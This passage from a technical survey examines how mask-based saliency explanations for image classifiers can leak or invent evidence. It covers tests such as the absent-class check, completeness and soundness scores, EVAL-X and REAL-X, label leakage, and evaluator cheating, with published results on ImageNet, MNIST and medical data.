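where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

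A ReLU neuron that responds to wheels might have an activation of 2.0 at some position in the photograph, so its bounds there are 0 and 2.0. If its activation in the masked image is 1.4 and the incoming gradient is −0.3, the neuron passes on −0.3. If the activation is 2.5, it passes on 0, so the optimiser gets no signal that a stronger wheel would improve the objective. If the photograph has no wheel there and the activation is 0, both bounds are 0, and even an activation of 0.4 in the masked image blocks the gradient.

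The rule has no weights to tune, but it doesn't guarantee that activations stay within their bounds. A change to the mask that helps one neuron can push another past its limit, and the blocked gradient then gives the optimiser no signal to bring it back. The rule therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### The absent-class test

An absent-class test applies the method to a class that the clean image does not contain. A good method should find no evidence for that class. Wagner and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which the classifier gave the true class a probability of at least 0.995. They normally chose the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. To make it easy for the method to fail, they started from a completely hidden image and dropped the size penalty, so the optimiser could reveal any amount of the image.

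Without the activation limit, the optimiser made four ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2015 (VGG16, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet) predict the absent class for every photograph. With the limit, it succeeded on two photographs (0.2%) for VGG16 and on none for the other three. VGG16's confidence was low for both, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that these photographs contained some real evidence for the class.

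One photograph showed an agama, a kind of lizard. Without the limit, the explanation for "limousine" consisted mainly of artificial structures, and VGG16 gave it a probability of 1. The explanation for "agama" was affected too, keeping far fewer pixels than it did with the limit, probably because the optimiser had created artificial structures that contributed to the classification. A user would have little reason to doubt that mask, since it supports the right answer.

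Wagner and colleagues then replaced the photograph with a black image and tried to produce each of 998 ImageNet classes, leaving out the classes the network predicted for the black image and for the grey fill-in. A black image contains no object, so any object has to come from the mask, which can set each colour channel anywhere between black and grey. Without the limit, mask leakage produced all 998 classes on all four networks. With the limit, the success rate was 0.1% on VGG16 and AlexNet and 0% on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

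The least likely class is a fairly easy test, because it probably shares few features with the picture. A similar breed of dog would be a harder one. The bounds stop the optimiser from adding features, but it can still hide features that count against a label, as in the four-pixel example, where each contribution either stays the same or falls to zero. Wagner and colleagues' results suggest that hiding such features is almost never enough to produce a very different class, but they don't show how often it produces a similar one.

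### What the limit makes possible

Because FGVis doesn't rely on smoothness, it can give every pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel. Its masks for VGG16 kept the yellow of school buses but mostly the edges of minivans. Wagner and colleagues checked this difference without masks by swapping the colour channels of whole photographs. VGG16 still recognised only 8.3% of 42 school buses it had classified correctly before the swap, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans.

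The finer masks also helped with medical images. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease and compared its FGVis masks with lesions that experts had marked in 89 photographs of the retina. With a required overlap of 50%, FGVis detected the smallest lesions, red dots a few pixels wide, in 86.0% of the images that had them, while an earlier method with coarser maps detected them in 50%. The coarser maps did better on haemorrhages, which are larger, with 97.2% against 90.5% for FGVis.

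On the deletion score, where lower is better, FGVis reached 0.0644 on ResNet-50 and 0.0636 on VGG16. RISE, which averages the classifier's scores over many random masks, was the best of the older methods at 0.1076 and 0.0980, while a sliding square scored 0.1421 and 0.1158. These results are weaker evidence about artifacts than those of the absent-class test. FGVis used the deletion game with grey as the fill-in, and the test also replaces deleted pixels with grey, so it measures almost exactly what FGVis optimised. The comparison also lacks a version of FGVis without the limit, which might have scored even better by exploiting artifacts.

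The limit relies on zero activation meaning a lack of information, which is only roughly true. Neurons add constants to their sums, so a plain grey image activates some of them. Given such an image, AlexNet spreads its probability almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, but GoogLeNet's output is only about as uncertain as an even guess among 59 classes. A neuron can therefore exceed its limit because of the grey itself, even when the mask reveals none of the image.

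The rule also excludes some real evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that classifiers use the absence of features as well as their presence. An image may score higher for "Irish setter" partly because it shows no snout of another breed. Suppose a neuron responds to a setter's coat and a spaniel's snout suppresses it. If a mask hides the snout, the neuron's activation rises above its level on the photograph, and FGVis blocks the gradient. The rise reflects how the classifier works, so FGVis may not show a user why the network rejected "Irish setter".

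### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues use class scores to compare the explanation with the clean image. They borrow the terms "complete" and "sound" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. Here, the statement is "the classifier gives image $x$ the label $a$", and the saliency map is its proof. The statement can be partly true, so the classifier's probability $f(x,a)$ on the clean image measures how true it is.

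The method has to produce a map $m$ for every label, including those the classifier rejects. Gupta and colleagues measure how convincing a map is by its insertion score $g(x,a,m)$, the label's average probability as the highest-ranked pixels appear on a grey background. For numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of at most 1, the method is $\alpha$-complete on this image and label if

$$g(x,a,m)\ge\alpha f(x,a)$$

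and $\beta$-sound if

$$g(x,a,m)\le\tfrac{1}{\beta}f(x,a).$$

Completeness sets a floor for the map's score and soundness sets a ceiling, and both depend on the clean image. The corresponding scores are

$$\alpha(x,a)=\min\Big\{\frac{\max(g,\varepsilon_1)}{f(x,a)},1\Big\},\qquad \beta(x,a)=\min\Big\{\frac{\max(f(x,a),\varepsilon_2)}{g},1\Big\}.$$

The thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ keep tiny probabilities from dominating the result. If a label's probability rises from 0.000001 on the clean image to 0.001 on the masked ones, the label is still far from proved, but without a threshold its soundness would be 0.001. With $\varepsilon_2=0.001$ it is 1. The mask that turned a bird into a frog with a score of 0.71 still has a soundness of only about 0.001. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the lowest score over all labels and average these scores over the images.

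The paper's example uses three maps for an ImageNet photograph to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Two maps come from the paper's own mask optimiser, one with a strong penalty on total variation and one with a weak penalty. The third comes from a mask-making network that Phang, Park and Geras published in 2020. The thresholds are zero in this example.

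| Map | Score for "desk" | Score for "desktop computer" | Lowest completeness | Lowest soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing (weight 0.01) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weak smoothing (weight 0.001) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

With weak smoothing, the map for "desktop computer" scores 0.29, more than twice the 0.13 on the clean photograph, so its soundness is only 0.44. Strong smoothing lowers the score to 0.15 and raises the soundness to 0.89. (Gupta and colleagues calculated soundness from unrounded scores, so dividing the rounded scores gives slightly different results.) An ordinary insertion test measures only "desk", where a higher score is better, and would have rated the weakly smoothed map higher.

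SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, includes the ceiling directly in its objective, which is to match the original output. A mask that overshoots that output, as the porcupine mask did, therefore counts as an error. For an absent class whose original probability is close to zero, an almost empty mask should in principle minimize the objective.

### Results on Imagenette

Gupta and colleagues measured both properties on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50. Their optimiser adjusts a 56 by 56 grid of values, enlarges it by a factor of four and replaces the hidden pixels with pixels from random training photographs.

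| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard settings | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, with one mask value per pixel | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Same, with a tenth of the smoothing weight | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, with grey as the fill-in | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang, Park and Geras | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
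| Blob in the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Going from a coarse mask to one value per pixel improves completeness by 0.02 but lowers soundness by 0.26. Weakening the smoothing has a similar effect. Designers had mostly defended coarse masks and smoothing on the grounds that the results look more natural to people. Gupta and colleagues' results justify both restrictions without relying on human taste, because unrestricted masks can also be used to justify labels that the network rejects.

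They describe the loss of completeness as small, which is true on Imagenette. The restrictions reduced completeness much more on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-18, where they tested only the two most probable labels. Completeness fell from 0.97 with neither restriction to 0.71 with both, while soundness rose from 0.19 to 0.75.

Masks optimised with other photographs as the fill-in had a completeness of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for masks optimised with grey, even though the test turns hidden pixels grey. Gupta and colleagues explain that the optimiser's task is harder when the label has to compete with the contents of another picture. A mask optimised with grey may also work only when a particular amount of the picture is visible, and lose its effect when the test keeps more or fewer pixels.

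A soundness score means little by itself. A random map scores 0.69 because it rarely supports any label, true or false. A blob in the centre beats Fong and Vedaldi's masks on both measures, though Gupta and colleagues used a public reimplementation of that method that differs slightly from the original. When they replaced each picture with one of its corners, which usually moved the subject out of the centre, the blob's scores fell to 0.50 and 0.54, while their own method still scored 0.76 and 0.84.

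### Why smooth masks prove fewer falsehoods

Gupta and colleagues also prove that smoothness helps in a simple setting. A linear classifier adds up the contributions of $d$ inputs, and the sum favours the correct label by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The input and weight vectors each have length 1, and no single value is much larger than the rest. After a random shuffle of the inputs, a mask may keep only an interval, an unbroken run of neighbouring inputs.

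The theorem has two parts, each holding with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the intervals are longer than some constant times $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$, at least one of them proves the correct label. If they are longer than a constant times $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta}$, none of them proves the wrong label.

A small case shows the idea. Suppose the shuffled contributions to the correct label are

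$$+2,\;-1,\;-1,\;+2,\;+2,\;-1,\;-1,\;+2,$$

which add up to +4. Any four neighbours add up to +2, so every interval of that length supports the correct label. A mask that can choose any four inputs can pick the four negative ones, get −4 and prove the wrong label.

With only eight inputs, an unlucky shuffle could still put all the negative ones side by side. Longer intervals make this unlikely, because each is a random sample of the inputs, and the average of a large random sample usually has the same sign as the average of the whole. The chance that a given interval misleads falls exponentially with its length. There are also few intervals to search. A picture of 50,176 pixels, read as one row, has 49,677 intervals of 500 pixels, but more than $10^{1200}$ sets of that size. An optimiser that can search all those sets will find a misleading one, even if such sets are extremely rare.

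The shuffle is the weak point of the argument. In a real photograph, the evidence for another label is often in one place, such as a computer on a desk, and a smooth mask can easily isolate it. The theorem therefore supports smoothness as a defence against scattered artifacts, but it doesn't cover compact objects whose label isn't the classifier's top prediction for the full image.

### One mask for every label

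A method can get a good soundness score without searching for proofs of the wrong labels. The network by Phang, Park and Geras doesn't receive a label as input, so it returns the same mask whichever label the tester asks about. That mask supports the classifier's top label, so the other labels score low on it and appear to have no proof.

Gupta and colleagues tried this trick with their own optimiser, reusing the correct label's mask for every other label. Soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. Completeness doesn't detect the trick because any label with a clean probability below $\varepsilon_1=0.01$ automatically scores 1, so only the top label matters when the classifier is sure about a photograph.

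Some methods reuse one mask for different labels. One test for this fault selects images where the second most probable label has a probability of at least 0.01, then measures the lowest completeness among the incorrect labels. Methods that reuse one mask did badly on it. The fault also appears in photographs that show both elephants and zebras. The Phang network produced identical masks for the two labels, containing both animals, while Gupta and colleagues' optimiser made a separate mask for each label.

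Methods can have the same fault even when nobody intends them to cheat. *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM and similar methods give nearly identical maps for an image's two most probable labels, and proposes a version of Grad-CAM that highlights only what distinguishes one label from the others. *PROVE* (2026) describes a related problem with maps for CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Such a map has to assign relevance somewhere, even if the object in the text is absent from the image. *PROVE* adds a small trained component that estimates the relevance of each image patch and how little evidence supports that estimate, so the output can show that nothing relevant was found.

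### Occluders with optimised content

An optimiser freely chooses the pixels of some occluders. Suppose such a patch, placed over a person's sunglasses, cuts the score for "sunglasses" from 0.90 to 0.05. Either the patch has hidden the sunglasses, or it adds evidence for another class, as the adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues do.

Pasting the patch onto clean photographs of people without sunglasses helps to separate these possibilities. There are no sunglasses to hide, so the patch should change the output no more than a plain grey patch of the same size does. If the grey patch raises the "ski mask" output from 0.01 to 0.02 and the optimised patch raises it to 0.60, the optimised patch adds evidence. This check applies the principle behind the absent-class test and soundness to the occluder itself, which should not supply evidence where the clean image has none.

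Shapley values divide a model's score among its inputs by hiding them in many combinations. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sets a general requirement for fill-ins, which should remove the patterns that the hidden inputs form without creating new ones. A pattern here is an effect that several parts have only in combination. Suppose a classifier's "bird" score is 0 with the forehead and beak hidden, 0.1 with only the forehead visible, 0.2 with only the beak and 0.9 with both. The joint pattern is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. Black squares over several parts can create a new pattern if they happen to form a black line.

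Ren and colleagues add up the strengths of all patterns in the masked images, subtract the level found in pure noise, and divide by the total for the original images. A lower ratio is better. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.66 for zeros, 0.80 for the mean colour, 0.73 for blur and 0.40 for content that depended on the visible parts. Fill-in values optimised for the purpose reached 0.12. On 20 images of handwritten digits, zeros scored 1.17, so the masked images contained more pattern strength than the originals. The optimised values have an advantage because their training objective penalises much of what the ratio measures. The ratio also combines surviving patterns with new ones, so it doesn't show which caused a high value.

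### BriarPatches

An optimiser can also take the clean image into account while it designs the patch. Gritsenko, D'Amour and colleagues (2018), in *BriarPatches*, wanted to let people paste a small round patch onto a photograph so that later classifiers couldn't read the person's perceived gender from it. They used an Inception v3 network trained on OpenImages, a collection whose photographs can carry many labels at once. The representation $r(x)$ consisted of the network's raw scores for "man", "woman" and one other label, such as "athlete". For a patch operation $P$, which puts the patch at a random place and angle, the objective was

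$$\min_P\;\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[r(P(x))\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[r(P(x))\mid A=0]\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert r(x)-r(P(x))\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $A$ is the photograph's gender label, which takes one of two values. The first term shrinks the difference between the two groups' average representations. The second penalises any change in scores between each clean photograph and its patched version. If the clean scores are (2, −3, 1) and the patched ones are (0, −2, 1), the squared differences sum to 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, and the penalty is $5\lambda$.

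The patch had almost no effect with a strong penalty. With a weak one, it cut the area under the curve for a gender classifier by about 0.16, making the groups harder to separate, but it also cut the average precision for "athlete" by about 0.27. A patch of random noise controlled for the effect of covering part of the picture.

Even with no penalty, the patches never removed the gender information completely, and a new classifier trained on the patched representations could still recover some of it. But the difference between the network's original "man" and "woman" scores no longer predicted gender better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.5. In one photograph, the probability of "man" fell from 0.362 to 0.002. Someone who looked only at the original scores would conclude that the patch had hidden the person's gender, although much of the evidence remained in altered form.

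The patch also lands at a random place, so it often can't work by covering the relevant features. It changes the representation through its own content, which suits Gritsenko and colleagues' purpose but would make it a poor explanation. Their penalty limits the side effects but doesn't distinguish hiding features from adding them, since it applies to photographs that have the attribute, where some change is intended.

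For an explanation, it would make more sense to apply the penalty only to photographs that lack the feature:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{with feature}}\big[f_c(P(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{without feature}}\big[\lVert r(x)-r(P(x))\rVert^2\big].$$

The patch may then change the output as much as needed where there is something to hide, but it has to stay neutral elsewhere. The photographs used for the final check should differ from those in the objective.

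### Patches that suppress a class

Testing a patch only on photographs without the feature can fail to show that the patch suppresses the class score. If a patch contains strong evidence against "dog", pasting it onto a picture of a car hardly changes the dog score, which is already near zero. The check therefore also needs photographs in which a dog is visible and the patch lies beside it. A neutral patch should leave the dog score in these photographs roughly unchanged.

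Hesse and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, though their aim was to study neurons. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches, but to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the neuron least. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the chosen ones. A corner patch usually leaves most of the object visible, so the large drops must come mainly from the content of the patch. The border can't be the main cause, because the random patches had similarly sharp borders and caused only small drops.

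A suppressing patch can be reasonable evidence rather than an artifact, as when a spaniel's snout lowers the score for "Irish setter". But such a patch shouldn't serve as an occluder, because the drop in score would then be a poor measure of how much the region underneath matters.

### Several objects, many classes and help for the right label

Soundness assumes that a photograph has one correct label. If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra with raw scores of 10 and 6, softmax gives the elephant a probability of 0.98 and the zebra 0.02. A good mask for "zebra" hides the elephant, and the zebra's probability may then rise to nearly 1. This mask is badly unsound by the definition, although it marks a real zebra that the network recognises. Gupta and colleagues leave extending soundness to several labels as an open problem.

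The absent-class test avoids this difficulty only if the class is missing from the picture, and a low probability doesn't prove that it is. Testers can use photographs for which people have listed all the objects. FGVis worked well on Wagner and colleagues' examples with two objects, such as an elkhound partly overlapping a ball, but they had deliberately chosen pairs from very different categories.

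Testing every label also takes a lot of computation. Gupta and colleagues' optimiser takes 2,000 steps per map and tries 10 random backgrounds at each step, so the classifier processes 20,000 masked images per map, or 20 million per photograph for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They reply that only the designer of a method has to do this computation, and that testing the few most probable labels is an alternative. But a short list can miss bad failures, such as the one for the frog label, which the classifier had almost completely ruled out. Adding some randomly chosen labels to the most probable ones would cover both kinds of error with a moderate amount of computation.

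Artifacts that favour the correct label are the hardest to detect. If the classifier gives the clean photograph a probability of 0.99 for "motorbike", even a masked image with a probability of 1 has a soundness of 0.99, so the score stays high however much false evidence the mask adds. An absent-class test doesn't check the "motorbike" label on this photograph, because the photograph contains a motorbike.

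Such patterns are easy to make. *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) describes patches that help a classifier reach the correct label, including a motorbike patch optimised using only pictures of motorbikes. If such a patch contains motorbike evidence of its own, pasting it onto photographs of other things should reveal that evidence. If it only strengthens features that a real motorbike already provides, it may have no effect on those photographs and pass the check. The activation limit offers some protection against such patches because it restrains features that grow stronger than in the original image. If the mask for the correct label becomes much smaller when the limit is switched off, as it did for the agama, invented evidence is a likely reason.

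## Stopping a trained explainer from hiding the answer in the mask

Mask optimisers start afresh for every image and take from a few seconds to a minute, which is too slow for video or for a hospital that wants a map with every scan. A masking network is a second neural network that learns from many training images to turn a picture directly into a mask. Dabkowski and Gal trained one on their four-part objective, and it makes more than a hundred masks per second on a standard graphics card.

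A trained explainer has another advantage besides speed. An optimiser that works on one picture can exploit any accident of that picture, whereas a network trained on 250,000 pictures has to learn rules that work on most of them. Such rules can still be shortcuts, and Dabkowski and Gal concede that the network could in theory learn adversarial masks, but they think this is hard in practice. When they drew boxes around the marked regions for GoogLeNet, 36.9% of the boxes failed to match the object, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed central box.

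### The ignored class

Dabkowski and Gal's network takes two inputs, the image and the class to explain. A ResNet-50 with fixed weights turns the image into a coarse grid of feature vectors $X_{ij}$, and the network learns one vector $C_s$ for each class $s$. It multiplies every feature vector by $\sigma(X_{ij}^\top C_s)$, a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks the vectors at locations that don't match the class. Later layers refine the resulting grid into a mask.

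When every training request named the photograph's true label, the network learned to ignore the request and mask the dominant object, because this rule never failed. Dabkowski and Gal therefore named a false class in 30% of the requests. For those requests they applied only the penalty on the mask's area, which is lowest when the mask is empty, so the network had to detect whether the requested class was present. After this training, it returned no mask when they requested "Irish setter" for a photograph without one.

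This is weaker evidence of passing the absent-class test than the same result from an optimiser, because for a false class the training loss directly rewards an empty mask and doesn't depend on the classifier. The ResNet-50 inside the masking network already recognises ImageNet's classes, so the network can leave the mask empty whenever its own features show no setter. If AlexNet wrongly detected a setter, the mask might still be empty, and the user wouldn't learn what caused the error. After training, the masking network runs without the classifier, so its masks are predictions of what the classifier uses.

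### A code between two networks

Dabkowski and Gal keep the classifier fixed. Two methods from 2018, L2X and INVASE, instead train a pair of networks together. A selector looks at the whole image and chooses which pixels stay visible, and a predictor names the class from those pixels. The predictor trains on masked images, so it avoids the confusion that grey or black patches cause in an ordinary classifier. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the shared objective as

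$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the image with everything else hidden, and $R$ grows with the number of visible pixels. L2X fixes that number in advance instead of penalising it.

Suppose each image shows a digit from 0 to 9, and ten of its pixel positions are also numbered 0 to 9. When the selector recognises a 7, it reveals only the pixel at position 7. The predictor learns that a visible pixel at position 7 means "7", whatever its colour. Together they reach perfect accuracy with a single pixel, which may lie in an empty corner of the image. Revealing the actual evidence for the digit would require showing several of its strokes, so the size penalty favours the single-pixel code.

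Jethani and colleagues prove that hiding the answer in the mask is optimal, not just possible. If the image fully determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the optimum of the joint objective reveals at most one pixel per image. The proof shows that there are enough such masks to give each label its own. Ten pixels, for example, allow eleven masks with at most one visible pixel, including the empty mask, which is enough for ten labels. A second lemma extends the argument to uncertain labels, where different masks can stand for different degrees of confidence. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 masks with at most two visible pixels, enough to represent about 30,000 degrees of confidence for each of ten digits.

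Mask leakage is clearest when the selector and predictor are trained jointly, because the predictor learns whatever code the selector develops in the masks, including codes that no person would notice. A fixed classifier may happen to respond to a bird-shaped hole, but it can't adapt to the masks because it was trained before they existed.

L2X learned such a code on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Its predictor was 96.0% accurate with one visible pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network given the full images. An independent evaluator given the same single pixels was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

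### Features that only decide a branch

Joint training can also produce selections that look sensible but leave out something important. Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets from the original evaluations of L2X and INVASE. Each example consists of eleven random numbers, and the eleventh determines which of the others affect the label. In one dataset, the label depends on the first two numbers if the eleventh is negative, and on the third to sixth otherwise.

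An example's explanation should include every number that matters for it, including the eleventh. But if the selector reveals numbers 1 and 2, the predictor can infer from that choice that the eleventh was negative. Revealing the eleventh too would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that when every branch uses a different set of features, the best joint solution omits any feature that only selects the branch.

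On three datasets of this kind, L2X selected the deciding number in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. L2X sometimes included it because L2X has to select a fixed number of features, which left room for an extra one. The paper gives a medical example using troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, doctors judge a patient's risk from heart imaging, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray is more useful. A jointly trained explainer could select the right scan for each patient without ever selecting troponin.

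### Training the predictor on random masks

The remedy is to keep the predictor from seeing the selector's masks while it learns. EVAL-X, the independent evaluator in the MNIST test, starts with a training image and flips a fair coin for every pixel. It hides the pixels that come up tails and trains a network to predict the label from the rest, with new coin flips each time:

$$\max_\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y\mid m(x,r);\eta)\big].$$

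The mask $r$ is independent of the image, so its shape carries no information about the label for the network to learn. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output becomes the true probability of the label given the visible pixels. The tester then freezes this network and feeds it the explanations.

REAL-X uses the same idea to build an explainer. Its predictor trains only on random masks, so the selector's masks never affect the predictor's weights. The selector learns to choose a few pixels that let the predictor classify accurately. Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X works about equally well whether they alternate between training the two networks or finish training the predictor first. They also built a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimiser but trains both networks jointly.

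| Method on MNIST | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because they differ mainly in joint training. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by revealing only a few pixels or none. The result for L2X partly reflects how Jethani and colleagues chose the settings. For each method, they used the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of the full-image network's, which favors methods that encode the answer in the choice of pixels. One pixel cannot identify a digit without such a code, and L2X might have scored better under EVAL-X if it had been allowed more pixels.

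REAL-X also loses about seven points under EVAL-X, although its predictor and the evaluator are trained the same way. A code shared between the selector and predictor can't explain this loss. The selector probably exploits quirks of the one predictor it trained against, as a mask optimised for a single classifier does.

If random masks keep each pixel with probability one half, about 392 of MNIST's 784 pixels stay visible, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 40. An explanation that shows 20 pixels is therefore unlike anything in the evaluator's training. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for every subset of the eleven features in their artificial data, and found only slightly lower scores. But each of those subsets had appeared many times in training, so the check is weak evidence about sparse masks on images. Choosing the share of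 visible pixels at random for each mask would cover sparse masks better.

The chest X-ray experiment used 5,600 images that were either normal or showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The explainers selected blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. L2X's predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% on the same selections, close to chance for two classes of nearly equal size. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X tended to show the margins of the heart, which doctors measure to diagnose the condition.

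The radiologists' ranking shows that REAL-X's selections contain usable evidence, but not that any particular classifier uses it, because the predictor in these experiments learned from the true labels. Explaining an existing classifier would require training the predictor on that classifier's outputs instead.

### Training the classifier alongside the masker

Żołna and colleagues instead let the classifier keep learning from the masks. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested how much this helps by changing one part of a masking network at a time. They fed their masker the internal activations of a ResNet-50 and trained it against either that fixed classifier or a pool of 30 saved versions of a classifier that kept training with masked images.

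The best objective combined a preservation game with a deletion game that made the classifier as uncertain as possible about the remaining picture. With this objective, the localisation error was 35.7% for the fixed classifier and 33.4% for the pool. The pool's masks were also larger, with an average value of 0.47 instead of 0.36.

A masker trained against a pool of classifiers covers whatever any classifier might use, as in Żołna and colleagues' example of the doubled pictures. Phang and colleagues warn that such a masker may be inadequate for explaining a specific classifier. The larger masks fit this reading. The lower localisation error does not contradict it, because a mask that covers the whole object will match the object's box better even if the deployed classifier looks only at the face.

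Whether continued training also encourages the networks to use the mask as a code for the class depends on the game. In the deletion game, the masker is trained to make the classifier uncertain. If the hole is shaped like a bird, a classifier trained on such holes learns to recognise them, which raises the masker's loss. In the preservation game, a mask shape that reveals the class lowers both networks' losses, as in L2X. Phang and colleagues found that inpainting the holes brought no major gain in localisation. They suggest that the continually trained classifier had learned to cope with unnatural masks and to classify from masked-out evidence, which would be mask leakage if that evidence lay in the shape of the hole.

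Their masker needed little training. After a short run with ten photographs per class, its localisation error was 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training on up to 1,250 photographs per class. It has only two convolutional layers and works best with the output of the classifier's last layers. With a fixed classifier, the error was 36.1% when the masker received the last two of five blocks and 48.2% when it received only the first. The late layers must therefore already contain most of the information about where the object is. But they also contain most of the classifier's decision, which a masker needs in order to encode the label.

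### Masks made for one label

A method that is given the label can reveal the answer without any code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls a method class-dependent if its map changes with the requested class. Dabkowski and Gal's network, LIME and Grad-CAM are all class-dependent. Such a method can hide whatever counts against the requested class, as the mask for class B did in the four-pixel example. In the paper's example, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", the estimated chance of readmission might rise from 55% to 80%.

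An explanation method that receives the true label can provably select features that predict that label better than the full input does. The extra accuracy can only have come from the label itself, so this is called label leakage. If the method doesn't receive the true label, its selected features can't, on average, outperform the full input. Giving the method the classifier's predicted label instead is safer, but the explanation can still make that label look more certain than it is.

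Their alternative is to judge a selection by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y\mid x_S)\big)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_S)}.$$

Here $x_S$ contains only the selected features. If a classifier gives a picture 0.6 for "wolf" and 0.4 for "husky", a mask that yields 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.56, even though it looks excellent as an explanation of "wolf". The divergence is zero for a mask that shows evidence for both animals and yields 0.6 and 0.4. REAL-X is a method of this kind. The 2023 paper adds FastSHAP-KL, a network that outputs scores for all the features in one pass.

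The experiments used heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. When the true label was the class to explain, many of the seven class-dependent methods selected a few features that gave it a higher likelihood than the whole input did. An imperfect evaluator could also cause this pattern. The new methods slightly exceeded the full input's likelihood on two of the datasets. Their theory rules this out for a perfect evaluator, so the excess indicates the size of the estimation error. The class-dependent methods had a larger excess, so leakage is the more likely explanation for most of it.

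When the class-dependent methods received the predicted label instead, the new methods did not always outperform them. On the retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL had an average log-likelihood of −1.400 as features were added back in order of importance, compared with −1.851 for FastSHAP, its class-dependent counterpart (higher is better). On the discharge notes, LIME did slightly better than the best of the new methods.

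A method that preserves all the class probabilities returns one map per image. Some methods looked sound because they did the same, but this didn't prove that they were. A map meant to justify "zebra" has to change when the user asks about "elephant", but a map meant to show what shaped the whole prediction doesn't. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath accept that class-dependent maps remain useful when the question concerns the same class for every input, such as which parts of a molecule stop a bacterium from growing.

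### Cheating the evaluator

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that EVAL-X doesn't detect every code. They used film reviews and a classifier that correctly labelled 92.5% of them as positive or negative. Their explainer receives only the review and the predicted label, without using any information about how the classifier chose that label. It uses the training data to find which words are more common in positive reviews and which in negative ones, then reveals the words in the review that most favour the predicted label.

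EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate on these explanations with ten words and 92.4% accurate with 100. Hsia and colleagues count an explanation as detected if accuracy falls by more than 10%, so neither was detected. With a single word, accuracy was 61.5%, and the explanation would have been detected. They also describe a more direct attack, in which someone who has the evaluator's weights searches the review for any one word that makes EVAL-X return the desired label.

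Unlike L2X's corner pixels, the revealed words really are evidence for the label, so EVAL-X accepts them, as it was designed to. But they would make a mixed review look entirely positive, and they would be the same for any classifier that returned the same label. Similarly, an image explainer could take the label "cow" and reveal grass, whether or not the classifier used the grass. EVAL-X can therefore show that visible pixels support a label, but not that they explain a model's decision.

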